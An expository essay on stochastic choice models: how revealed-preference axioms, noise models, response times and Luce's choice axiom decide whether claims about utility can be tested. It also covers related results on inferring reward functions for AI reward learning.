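# How stochastic choice models make claims about utility testable

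## Utility functions, choice frequencies and what could refute a utility claim

A stochastic choice model gives the probability that a chooser will pick each option in any given set. Economists use such models to study consumers, psychologists use them to study judgement, and AI developers use them to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a training signal. The first models came from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, trace two broad classes of model back to Thurstone's law of comparative judgement and Luce's choice axioms. In each field, the models relate how much a person values an option, which nobody can observe directly, to a count of how often the person picks it.

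Claims about value usually take the form of a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better-liked options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday destination who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters in an ordinal utility function. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare every pair of options. Transitivity means that if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they also like C at least as much as A.

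Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, because they record only the order of the options. A coin flip between options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a coin flip between 0 and 5. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the options in the same order but gives the second coin flip the higher average. A cardinal utility function also measures the distances between options, and the usual way to obtain one is to ask about lotteries. Suppose the holidaymaker is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well. This method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the average of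 the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances.

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A choice probability is the share of times the chooser would pick an option if offered the same menu many times, and p(a,b) is the probability of picking a from the menu {a, b}. If the holidaymaker faces the menu {Cardiff, Bangkok} a hundred times and picks Cardiff eighty times, the estimate of p(Cardiff, Bangkok) is 0.8. A noise model is a rule that turns utilities into choice probabilities. In a crude noise model, the chooser picks the option with higher utility nine times in ten, however large the gap. If Cardiff has higher utility than Bangkok, that rule gives p(Cardiff, Bangkok) = 0.9. To rationalise a set of choices is to find a utility function, alone or together with a noise model, that reproduces them.

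### How any behaviour can maximise some utility

Without a noise model, a utility function amounts to the claim that the chooser always takes an option with the highest utility. On its own, this claim doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

If a chooser is indifferent between all the options, every option has the same utility, so whatever they pick has the highest utility available. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function therefore fits every possible dataset of purchases, so utility maximisation has no testable implications without further restrictions. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions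 that make a given policy (a rule for acting in each state) optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, that set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore recast the task as an optimisation problem, which needs a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit.

Ruling out ties does not help much, because a utility function can also reward the agent for whatever it did. If the agent's policy picks action π(h) after history h, let the utility of action a after h be 1 when a = π(h) and 0 otherwise. Every deviation then scores strictly worse than the actual behaviour. (If deviating could prolong the agent's life, one deviation might lead to many later rewards, so utility must stay at 0 from the first deviation onward.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on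 the ground, which this construction makes a perfect maximiser. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to argue that a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* replies that the argument is technically sound but misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The problem for testing is that someone who builds the function from a record of past behaviour has no values to assign to situations outside the record, so the function makes no predictions.

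A subtler device is to redescribe the options. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice picks staying home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. No ranking of the three options yields those choices. Maurice explains that staying home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we therefore count "home" as two options, his choices fit a ranking of home-instead-of-Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home-instead-of-mountaineering.

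Sometimes this repair is plainly right. Amartya Sen's dinner guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness to the host, who gets what is left. It would be perverse to call that guest inconsistent. But the repair needs a limit, because if we describe options finely enough ("Cardiff, on offer on the morning of 3 March"), none of them ever comes up twice and no two choices can clash. Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher James Dreier proposed a milder test, which is whether Maurice would rank home-instead-of-Rome above mountaineering if he could somehow face that choice. Mamou objects with a second character, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because Rome leaves her homesick when she could have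 stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story implies the ranking that Dreier's test requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more relaxed response, which is to accept that any preferences can fit expected utility theory and use the theory to organise a description of what someone wants, rather than as a standard they might fail. This position is coherent, but anyone who takes it gives up on testing. A practical way to keep a utility claim testable is to fix the list of options before looking at the choices and then stick to it.

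### When one reversal is enough

Two assumptions restore the empirical content of a utility claim. The first is that the chooser strictly prefers one option to the other in every pair, which rules out a constant utility function. The second is that utility attaches to options from a fixed list, not to occasions or to the act of choosing. This rules out assigning higher utility to whatever was chosen, and splitting one option into several after seeing the choices.

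Under these assumptions, a single reversal refutes every utility function. Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff from {Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff} and later picks Bangkok from {Bangkok, Cardiff}. The first choice requires u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) and the second requires the opposite. Such reversals violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Under this axiom, someone who picks a when b is on the menu must never pick b when a is on the menu. The simplest violation is to pick different options from the same menu on two occasions.

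Maurice's circular choices show a limit of the axiom. He never reverses himself on any one pair, so his three choices satisfy it, although no ranking of home, Rome and mountaineering fits them. Detecting the inconsistency requires either a ban on longer cycles or a menu with all three options, from which any choice will contradict one of his earlier ones.

Sydney Afriat published a complete test for shopping in 1967. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four apples and one loaf, although one apple and four loaves would have cost only $6. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one apple and four loaves, although Monday's basket would now have cost only $6. If more food is always better, Monday's purchase shows that the shopper prefers the first basket, and Tuesday's shows the reverse. The generalised axiom of revealed preference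 (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. Dziewulski and colleagues state Afriat's theorem as follows: a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises it.

The theorem also turns the search for a utility function into a routine calculation. Write x_t for the basket bought on occasion t and p_t for the prices. One looks for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

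u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here λ_t works as an exchange rate between money and utility. A different basket may be better than the one the shopper bought, but only by as much as its extra cost is worth at that rate. Linear programming finds such numbers or shows that none exist. No finite set of purchases that passes GARP can refute concavity, which is roughly the idea of diminishing returns. A constant utility function would explain any set of purchases, but it is ruled out by the weak assumption that near any basket there is a slightly better one.

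Economists who apply such tests to people usually report a consistency score for each person, because a pass or fail would tell them little. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed scores from supermarket purchases and from risky budget decisions in an experiment, and found no correlation between the two. So a good score in one setting is poor evidence that a utility function will describe someone's choices in another.

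### People reverse their own choices

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave MBA students at the Wharton School thirteen pairs of gambles to choose between, one of which repeated an earlier pair. Of 348 students, 31.6 per cent changed their answer the second time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen by flipping a coin.

Students who played one of their chosen gambles for stakes of up to $10 reversed their choices at about the same rate as students who only received a flat $2. Reversals were less common when the repeat came straight after the original (13.3 per cent of only 30 students) than when there were at most three other pairs in between (24.1 per cent). Camerer suspected that poor memory explained the difference. If so, the lower figure may overstate how firm the students' preferences were, since a student can remember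 an answer and repeat it without having a firm preference.

The 31.6 per cent also reflects more than error. The students could not say they were indifferent, and Camerer had given both gambles in each small-stakes pair the same expected value, which must have made many of the choices close. The figure is still not unusual. Kovalenko and colleagues, who analysed 142 people's answers to the same 91 lottery questions on two occasions, report a range of 20 to 30 per cent in earlier studies, with some tasks close to 50.

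### No noise, free noise and restricted noise

A holidaymaker picked Cardiff over Bangkok 80 times out of 100. Whether this record supports or contradicts the claim that Cardiff has the higher utility depends on how much noise one allows in the choices.

If the model allows no noise, the twenty choices of Bangkok refute the claim that the other city has higher utility, and a single one would have been enough. The choices of the other city refute the opposite claim, so the test rules out every strict ranking of the two cities. At human reversal rates, this happens to nearly everyone. Someone who reverses on 30 per cent of repeated questions, independently from one question to the next, has less than a 3 per cent chance of answering ten of them without a reversal.

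If the noise can take any form, no record of choices can count against a claim about utility. Eighty choices of Cardiff could come from either a person who prefers Cardiff and occasionally slips or one who prefers Bangkok and usually picks the option they like less. Daniel Filan raised the extreme case with Shah on the podcast AXRP (2020), where a perfect chooser behaves exactly like a perfectly bad chooser with the opposite reward.

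A claim about utility becomes testable when the model restricts the noise. Suppose the only restriction is that the chooser takes the better option at least half the time, independently on each occasion. If Bangkok were better, the chance of seeing eighty or more choices of Cardiff in a hundred would be below one in a billion. Such a record is therefore strong evidence that Cardiff is better, and the twenty choices of Bangkok are consistent with that ranking. This restriction allows a test only of the order of the options. Tighter noise models also restrict how choice probabilities vary with the difference in utility or, like Luce's axiom, how choices from one menu relate to choices from another.

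Camerer's data show how a modest allowance for noise can change whether choices count as evidence against expected utility theory. Two of the pairs of gambles, with prizes of nothing, $10,000 and $25,000, offered the same trade, which was to give up a 40 per cent chance of the middle prize for an extra 20 per cent chance of each of the other two. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same answer to both, whatever a person's utilities. Of 58 students, 17 per cent gave different answers. Without an allowance for noise, the theory is false of each of them. Camerer instead took the 13.3 per cent reversal rate for back-to-back repeats as the expected error rate, and chance could easily produce the difference between that and 17 per cent in samples of this size. The direction of the switches might still be evidence against the theory. Students making up 14 per cent of the sample switched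 from the safer gamble to the riskier and 3 per cent switched the other way, whereas independent slips with the same choice probability in both pairs would produce the two kinds of switch equally often. But that is about eight students against two, too few to tell whether the imbalance is due to chance.

Adding a noise model creates another possible source of error, because the test then applies to the utilities and the noise model together. Kovalenko and colleagues cite work in which adding different noise models to the same underlying theory led to opposite predictions.

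Noise models are also only one of several sources of testability. With a fixed list of options, the weak axiom already rules out some patterns of choice. GARP does the same once we assume that more is better, and expected utility theory also requires equal answers to equal trades. These restrictions would be enough to test a ranking for a chooser who never wavered, and a noise model would add little. They are no longer enough when the same person picks Cardiff from a menu on some days and Bangkok from the same menu on others.

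## Why unrestricted noise makes every utility claim irrefutable

Noise that averages zero can still make a chooser pick the worse option most of the time. Suppose option y is better than option x by 1 unit of utility, and the chooser takes whichever option seems better at the moment of choice. Let the noise add 1.5 to x's apparent utility with probability 0.7 and subtract 3.5 with probability 0.3. The noise averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 − 1.05 = 0. But 70 per cent of the time x seems better by 0.5, so the chooser picks it. The other 30 per cent of the time x seems worse by 4.5, and the chooser picks y.

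The same 70 per cent also fits a chooser for whom x is better by 1. Noise of +0.9 with probability 0.7 and −2.1 with probability 0.3 again averages zero, and x wins by 1.9 or loses by 1.1. Watching the two choosers for longer would measure the 70 per cent more precisely but would not tell them apart. The holidaymaker's record was informative because of the restriction that the better option wins at least half the time. Noise that averages zero does not guarantee this, so it has to be assumed separately.

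### Frequencies do not reveal even the direction of a preference

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general result. In their random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, but the difference between two options varies from one occasion to the next. The average of this difference must equal the difference between the fixed utilities, and the chooser takes whichever option is ahead on that occasion. Unless the model further restricts how the difference varies, choice frequencies can't show which option has the higher utility. An option's choice frequency gives the share of occasions on which it is ahead, but the average difference also depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Specialists in stochastic choice already knew this result, though they rarely stated it.

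Their definition rules out gaps in the distribution, so noise that jumps between two values does not strictly qualify. The example meets the definition if x's lead is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 70 per cent of occasions, and y's lead is spread evenly between 0 and 9 on the rest. The average leads are still 0.5 and 4.5, so y is still better by 1 on average.

An ordinary model of changing tastes can produce noise this lopsided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a choice between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. An amount m has utility m^α, where α measures the person's appetite for risk and varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The gamble is better only when α exceeds 1, so the person takes the certain payment 60 per cent of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is about 1.05, against 1 for the certain payment, because its utility is up to 2.31 higher when α is above 1 but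 at most 0.83 lower when α is below 1. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

This example depends on how one compares utilities across occasions. The formula sets the utility of 1 at 1 whatever the person's mood. One could equally set the utility of 20 at 1 on every occasion without changing any choice. The gamble would then always be worth 0.05 and the certain payment would average about 0.096, reversing the ranking. So "the option with the higher average utility" has no meaning without a common scale for all the occasions. One could instead define preferring x as wanting it more on most occasions. Frequencies would then reveal preference by definition, but the claim would no longer cover how much more the person wants one option than the other. In the opening example, someone who always gave the chooser x because of the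 70 per cent figure would leave the chooser worse off by an average of 1 unit of utility per occasion.

### How to match any frequency

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that even quite strong restrictions on the noise may leave this freedom intact. Quantal response equilibrium is a theory of games proposed by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995. A random disturbance shifts each player's expected payoff from each action, and the player takes the action with the highest disturbed payoff. Each player correctly anticipates how often the others will take each action. Economists had fitted the theory, often closely, to experiments on auctions, bargaining and coordination. Some wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium, in which players make no mistakes, as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues asked how much evidence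 a close fit provides for the theory.

Their Theorem 1 covers any finite game and any frequencies of play in which every action has some chance of being played. Whatever the payoffs, mean-zero disturbances can reproduce those frequencies exactly, even if they must be independent across a player's actions. They can also do so if they must have the same distribution for every action, provided they may be correlated. Haile and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to a single chooser, because once the opponents' behaviour is known, each player faces an ordinary choice among options with known average payoffs.

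With two options, the proof for independent noise generalises the opening example. Suppose y's utility exceeds x's by H, and let p be the share of choices that x should get. The noise on x is a bonus A, larger than H, with probability p and a penalty of pA/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. Option x comes out ahead only when it gets the bonus, so the chooser picks it with probability p. The opening example has H = 1, A = 1.5 and p = 0.7. With the same bonus, a penalty of 148.5 on one occasion in a hundred raises x's share to 99 per cent. Option y can have its own noise too. In the opening example, moving y up or down by 0.4 on the toss of a coin changes no choice, because x was winning by 0.5 or losing by 4.5.

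The noise on x and y can have identical distributions and still produce the choices in the opening example. In one case, the noise on y is a random point on a circular track 5 units long, marked from −2.5 to 2.5, and the noise on x is the point 1.5 units further along. Taken separately, each is equally likely to fall anywhere on the track, so both have the same distribution and average zero. Seven times in ten, x's noise is 1.5 higher than y's. Three times in ten, the step runs past 2.5 and continues from −2.5, which leaves x's noise 3.5 lower. These are the same differences as in the opening example, so the chooser again picks x 70 per cent of the time. On a longer track, the same step runs past the end less often, so x's share can come as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

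Assuming that noise is both independent and identically distributed across options does limit which choice patterns the model allows. If the noise on each option is a separate draw from one distribution, x's noise exceeds y's by more than 1 exactly as often as y's exceeds x's by more than 1. These two events can't happen together, so each happens at most half the time, and an option whose utility is lower by 1 can't be chosen over the other more than half the time. Most applications of quantal response equilibrium make both assumptions, usually with a particular formula for the noise. Haile and colleagues argue that the testable content then comes from the assumption about noise, which researchers usually make for convenience.

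In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the theorem mainly limits what a good fit can show about the theory of noisy play. If the noise is unrestricted, even a perfect fit in one game is no evidence for the theory, however many times people play. Outside the laboratory, an observer wants to learn the payoffs, and the theorem implies that the frequencies of play in a single game carry no information about them.

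Fixing the noise distribution is not enough either if all the data come from one menu. Haile and colleagues cite Berry's 1994 result that, for any given noise distribution and any choice frequencies from that menu, some set of average utilities will reproduce those frequencies. An observer who is free to choose either the noise distribution or the average utilities can therefore fit any data from one menu.

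Tests become possible when the payoffs change and the noise distribution doesn't. Suppose an experimenter changes the payoffs, and we rank the options by how much each one's expected payoff has risen. Haile and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the top option must not fall, and neither must the probability of choosing one of the top two, one of the top three and so on. If only x improves, for example, the chooser must pick x at least as often as before. This prediction holds for any noise distribution that stays the same when the payoffs change, but Haile and colleagues concede that larger stakes might increase the noise.

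### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Choosers in these models always take the option that seems better to them at the time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption too. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so it plays the same role as a noise model for repeated choices. They assume an observer who knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do, but must still split the policy into a planner and a reward.

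Their Theorem 1 shows that behaviour does not rule out any reward function. For any policy, every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. This is easier to prove than Haile and colleagues' theorem, because the planner's errors need not average out. The ambiguity remains no matter how many situations the observer sees the person in.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, and they show that several absurd pairs do very well on this measure. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with Shah's construction, a reward for doing whatever the person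 in fact does. A third reverses the signs, combining a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward with a penalty for whatever the person does.

These absurd pairs are simple, each at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A short program can run that simplest pair's planner on its reward to obtain the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. Similarly, two minus signs turn a sensible description of someone's goals and biases into a description of a person who wants exactly the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. Filan's perfectly bad chooser is one example.

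Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would call reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as biased, so the policy alone may not settle such details. This part of the case is less secure, because the policy itself also needs a long program, and the conjecture requires the reasonable pair to need a longer one. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for the policy might contain both. Even then, the absurd pairs and the reversed pair would be only a few lines longer than the reasonable one.

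Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the program "0" and every other pair has an enormously long one. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as negation take little code, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even small differences in length matter, because a standard simplicity prior, which assigns probabilities before any evidence comes in, halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Ten bits' worth of minus signs would therefore make the sensible pair about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. In a language whose basic instruction finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the sensible pair could be the one that needs the extra code, which would reverse the odds. Observation could not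 correct this mistake, because both pairs predict the same actions.

A mistake of this kind could be harmful when a system acts on someone's behalf. Using a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy such a system follows, some reward function makes it fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The person's behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or which behaviour counts as a mistake. They point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions. Any noise model that lets an observer infer utilities from choices has to include a normative assumption.

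### Requiring better options to win more often

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of Haile and colleagues' paper by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Each option must have some chance of being picked, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs. Raising only one option's payoff must raise that option's probability. Finally, an option with a higher expected payoff must have a higher probability, a condition they call monotonicity. In the opening example, monotonicity excludes the story in which y is better.

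These conditions rule out a lot even though they specify no formula for the noise. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins if the choices are Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wins otherwise. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, except that Row gains 9 for Up and Left. Up is therefore better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than one time in six. Left is better for Column whenever Row plays Up less than half the time.

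If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would favour Left. Up would then be better for Row, and by monotonicity Row would play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. Only 16.7 per cent of possible combinations of frequencies satisfy both limits. The conditions also imply that Row plays Up more often as the prize for Up and Left grows. Nash equilibrium predicts no such change, but laboratory experiments find it.

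Monotonicity can fail even with ordinary noise. Goeree and colleagues imagine three options worth 1, 2 and 3, each with independent, normally distributed noise. The variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. They estimate that the chooser would pick the worst option about half the time. An exact calculation gives about 26 per cent, but the middle option is still almost never chosen, because its noise is too small to make up the difference in value between it and the best option. This failure cannot occur if the noise terms are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution the same.

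Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave in this non-monotone way. This is somewhat reassuring for games with money payoffs, where an experimenter can check whether people choose the better-paid action more often. The same check is harder for private tastes, because the researcher would first need to know which option the person likes better, which is what the researcher was trying to infer from the choices.

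### What response times can reveal

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take another route, which is to record how long each choice takes. Let p be the probability of picking x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of x choices that the chooser makes within time t, and F_y(t) the corresponding share of y choices. Their condition is

F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)]·F_x(t) for every t.

If the inequality holds, every model of the kind considered here that reproduces the choices and the response times gives x at least as high a utility as y. If the inequality is also strict at some t, x's utility must be strictly higher. Neither conclusion requires specifying the shape of the noise.

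Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the choices made within any time limit must include at least as many of x as of y. Choices of y therefore must not be too much faster than choices of x, and the limit depends on p. When p is 0.5, the share of y choices made within any given time must be no larger than the share of x choices. When p is 0.7, the factor p/(1 − p) is 7/3, so if the chooser makes 30 per cent of the x choices within two seconds, they may make up to 70 per cent of the y choices in that time.

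The added assumption is that larger utility gaps produce faster answers, a relation psychologists call the chronometric function. The gap includes the noise the chooser experiences on that occasion, and the same unknown curve must link gaps to times whichever option is ahead. Each response time then corresponds to a certain gap. If x is chosen in at least half the answers given within every time limit, then x leads y by more than any given amount at least as often as y leads x by more than that amount. Adding up over all possible amounts shows that x's average lead can't be negative, so x's utility is at least as high as y's.

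The smooth version of the opening example fails this test. Suppose a response takes 1/gap seconds. Because x never leads by more than 1, no choice of x takes less than a second. But y leads by more than 1 in eight-ninths of its wins, so every choice made in under a second is for y. An observer who recorded the times would not conclude that x is better from its 70 per cent share of choices. The test would not establish that y is better either, since for long time limits it requires the preferred option to win at least half of all choices. Response times can therefore confirm the more frequent choice or leave the question open.

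A researcher who believes in a standard noise model loses little by using this condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition will hold in the data and identify the right preference whenever the true model combines symmetric noise with a chronometric function. The same is true for the standard drift-diffusion models of psychology, in which a chooser accumulates noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a boundary for one of the two options.

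There is good evidence that people decide faster when the decision is easy in tasks where the answer can be checked independently, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. For risky choices and choices between earlier and later payments, the studies that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite offer less independent support, because they first estimated people's utilities with a logit model, one of the noise models that the response-time condition is meant to replace. Some people may also be impulsively drawn to one option, which would make them choose it quickly even when the utility gap is small.

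Response times do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed-reward problem. If Filan's perfectly bad chooser also answered faster when the gap was large, its response times would match the ordinary chooser's too. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that people take the option that seems better.

### Response times in experiments and reward learning

Repeated choices with reliable timings allow a practical test. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used two existing datasets of this kind. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, and in the other, 30 people each made 200. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used each person's choices involving one reference lottery to predict that person's choices between the other lotteries.

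The response-time method correctly predicted 76 per cent of the new choices in the larger dataset and 72 per cent in the smaller one. The best standard method correctly predicted 60 and 59 per cent. An earlier application to snack choices had predicted 81 per cent correctly.

These predictions used a companion theorem that assumes symmetric noise, because the assumption-free condition often leaves pairs unranked. If someone prefers both a and b to the reference lottery, choice frequencies and transitivity don't show which they like better. The method compares the time by which half of all trials between a and the reference have ended in a choice of a with the corresponding time for b. Under symmetric noise, the noisy utility difference is at least as large as the true one in half the trials, so the person prefers the lottery with the shorter time.

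The comparison does not isolate the effect of better assumptions about noise, because the standard methods also required each person's utilities to follow a formula for attitudes to risk, whereas the response-time method could rank the lotteries in any order. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair, they could predict exact choice frequencies, but the response-time method's advantage disappeared. Its average error was 21 percentage points in the larger dataset, compared with 14 for the best standard method, and 26 in the smaller dataset, compared with 19. No single standard method was better in both datasets.

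Happiness surveys raise the same problem, because an answer such as "fairly happy" only roughly measures a feeling whose distribution nobody observes. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) confirmed the link between response times and the strength of the feeling in an online survey experiment, and proposed using it to test the usual assumptions about how that feeling is distributed. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extended the approach to other hidden quantities, including willingness to pay and the intensity of preferences.

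AI researchers have begun to use response times in reward learning, where a program learns from people's comparisons of responses how to score them. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) deals with datasets that pool choices from many people with different tastes and don't record who made which choice. A model trained on the choices alone may rank responses differently from people's average utility, so the paper uses response times to try to recover that average.

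*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model which sees only preference labels can't always adapt to a new kind of person, and argues that response times remove the obstacle. It assumes a drift-diffusion process in which evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward difference until it reaches +½ for one response or −½ for the other. The average finishing point, which depends only on the choice frequencies, equals the drift rate multiplied by the average response time, so dividing it by the average response time gives the reward difference.

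Unlike Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' condition, this calculation gives the size of a preference, but it needs a complete model of how choices and delays arise. If an annotator is slow because a response is long, or fast because they have stopped reading, using the delay in the formula will distort the estimate of reward.

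## Luce's choice axiom and the predictions it commits to

Goeree and colleagues' conditions require people to choose better options more often, but the margin can be any size. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a much stricter rule, which uses equations to relate choices from one menu to choices from another.

Write p(a, A) for the probability of picking option a from menu A, and p(B, A) for the probability that the pick from A belongs to a smaller menu B. Luce's choice axiom is that

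p(a, A) = p(B, A) × p(a, B)

whenever a belongs to B and B is part of A. Once we know that the pick falls in B, the chances within B must be the same as if nothing else had been on offer. Suppose a holidaymaker offered Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam picks Cardiff or Bangkok 90 per cent of the time, and picks Cardiff two times in three when Amsterdam is not available. Cardiff must then get two-thirds of 90 per cent, or 60 per cent, of the choices from the full menu. The holidaymaker need not think in two stages, because the axiom concerns only frequencies. Luce also assumed positivity, which means that each option in a pair has some chance of being picked.

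### From the axiom to a weight for each option

Together, the axiom and positivity imply that every option has a fixed positive weight and that the chooser picks options in proportion to their weights. To derive this, start with two options a and b on a larger menu A, and let B be the pair {a, b}. The axiom gives

p(a, A) = p({a, b}, A) × p(a, b)
p(b, A) = p({a, b}, A) × p(b, a).

Dividing one line by the other cancels the common factor:

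p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, b) / p(b, a).

So the odds between a and b are the same on every menu that contains both. (The common factor can't be zero. If a had no chance of being picked from A, positivity would make p({a, b}, A) zero for every other option b, and the chooser would never pick anything.)

Now choose any option r as a reference and give it a weight of 1. Let the weight of every other option x be its odds against the reference, v(x) = p(x, r)/p(r, x). On the menu {x, y, r}, x has odds of v(x) against r and y has odds of v(y) against r, so the odds of x against y are v(x)/v(y). Because odds are constant, this ratio holds on every other menu too. The probabilities on a menu are therefore proportional to the weights, and since they must add up to 1,

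p(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all options b in A).

This is the Luce model. Conversely, any positive weights satisfy the axiom, because p(B, A) is then the total weight of B divided by that of A, and multiplying it by v(a) divided by the total weight of B gives v(a) divided by the total weight of A.

Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok two times in three and Bangkok over Amsterdam three times in four. If Amsterdam's weight is 1, Bangkok's is 3 and Cardiff's is 6, so the model predicts shares of 60 per cent for Cardiff, 30 for Bangkok and 10 for Amsterdam when all three are available. Setting Bangkok's weight to 1 instead makes Cardiff's 2 and Amsterdam's 1/3, which gives the same shares. Only the ratios affect choices, so multiplying all the weights by a common factor leaves the predictions unchanged. Taking logarithms of the original weights gives scores of about 1.79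 for Cardiff, 1.10 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, and multiplying the weights by a common factor adds the same constant to every score.

Getting utilities from these scores, or weights, requires a further assumption. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, points out that the axiom allows any rule for turning utilities into weights, provided the rule can produce every positive weight. If utility is the logarithm of the weight, Cardiff's lead over Bangkok (0.69) is smaller than Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam (1.10). If utility is the weight itself, Cardiff's lead is larger (3 against 2). The choices are identical in both cases, so under the axiom, choice frequencies can test the order of the utilities, as long as higher utility means a higher weight, but not which gap is bigger.

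The economist Daniel McFadden closed this gap in 1974 by assuming that the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. Breitmoser notes that this amounts to assuming the exponential form for pairs. Breitmoser instead derives the form from the idea that adding the same amount to every utility should leave choices unchanged. Given this, if an option's weight is the same function of its utility in every situation, the ratio of two weights can depend only on the difference between the utilities, so the weight must be an exponential function of utility.

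### Luce's condition and Arrow's

Constant odds are also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The name causes confusion because the economist Kenneth Arrow had already used it for something else. His best-known condition of that name concerns voting rules, but for a single chooser his principle is a form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. If any of the options a person might pick from a large menu are also on a smaller menu drawn from it, those shared options must be exactly the ones the person might pick from the smaller menu. The principle restricts which options a person can choose but not how often they choose each.

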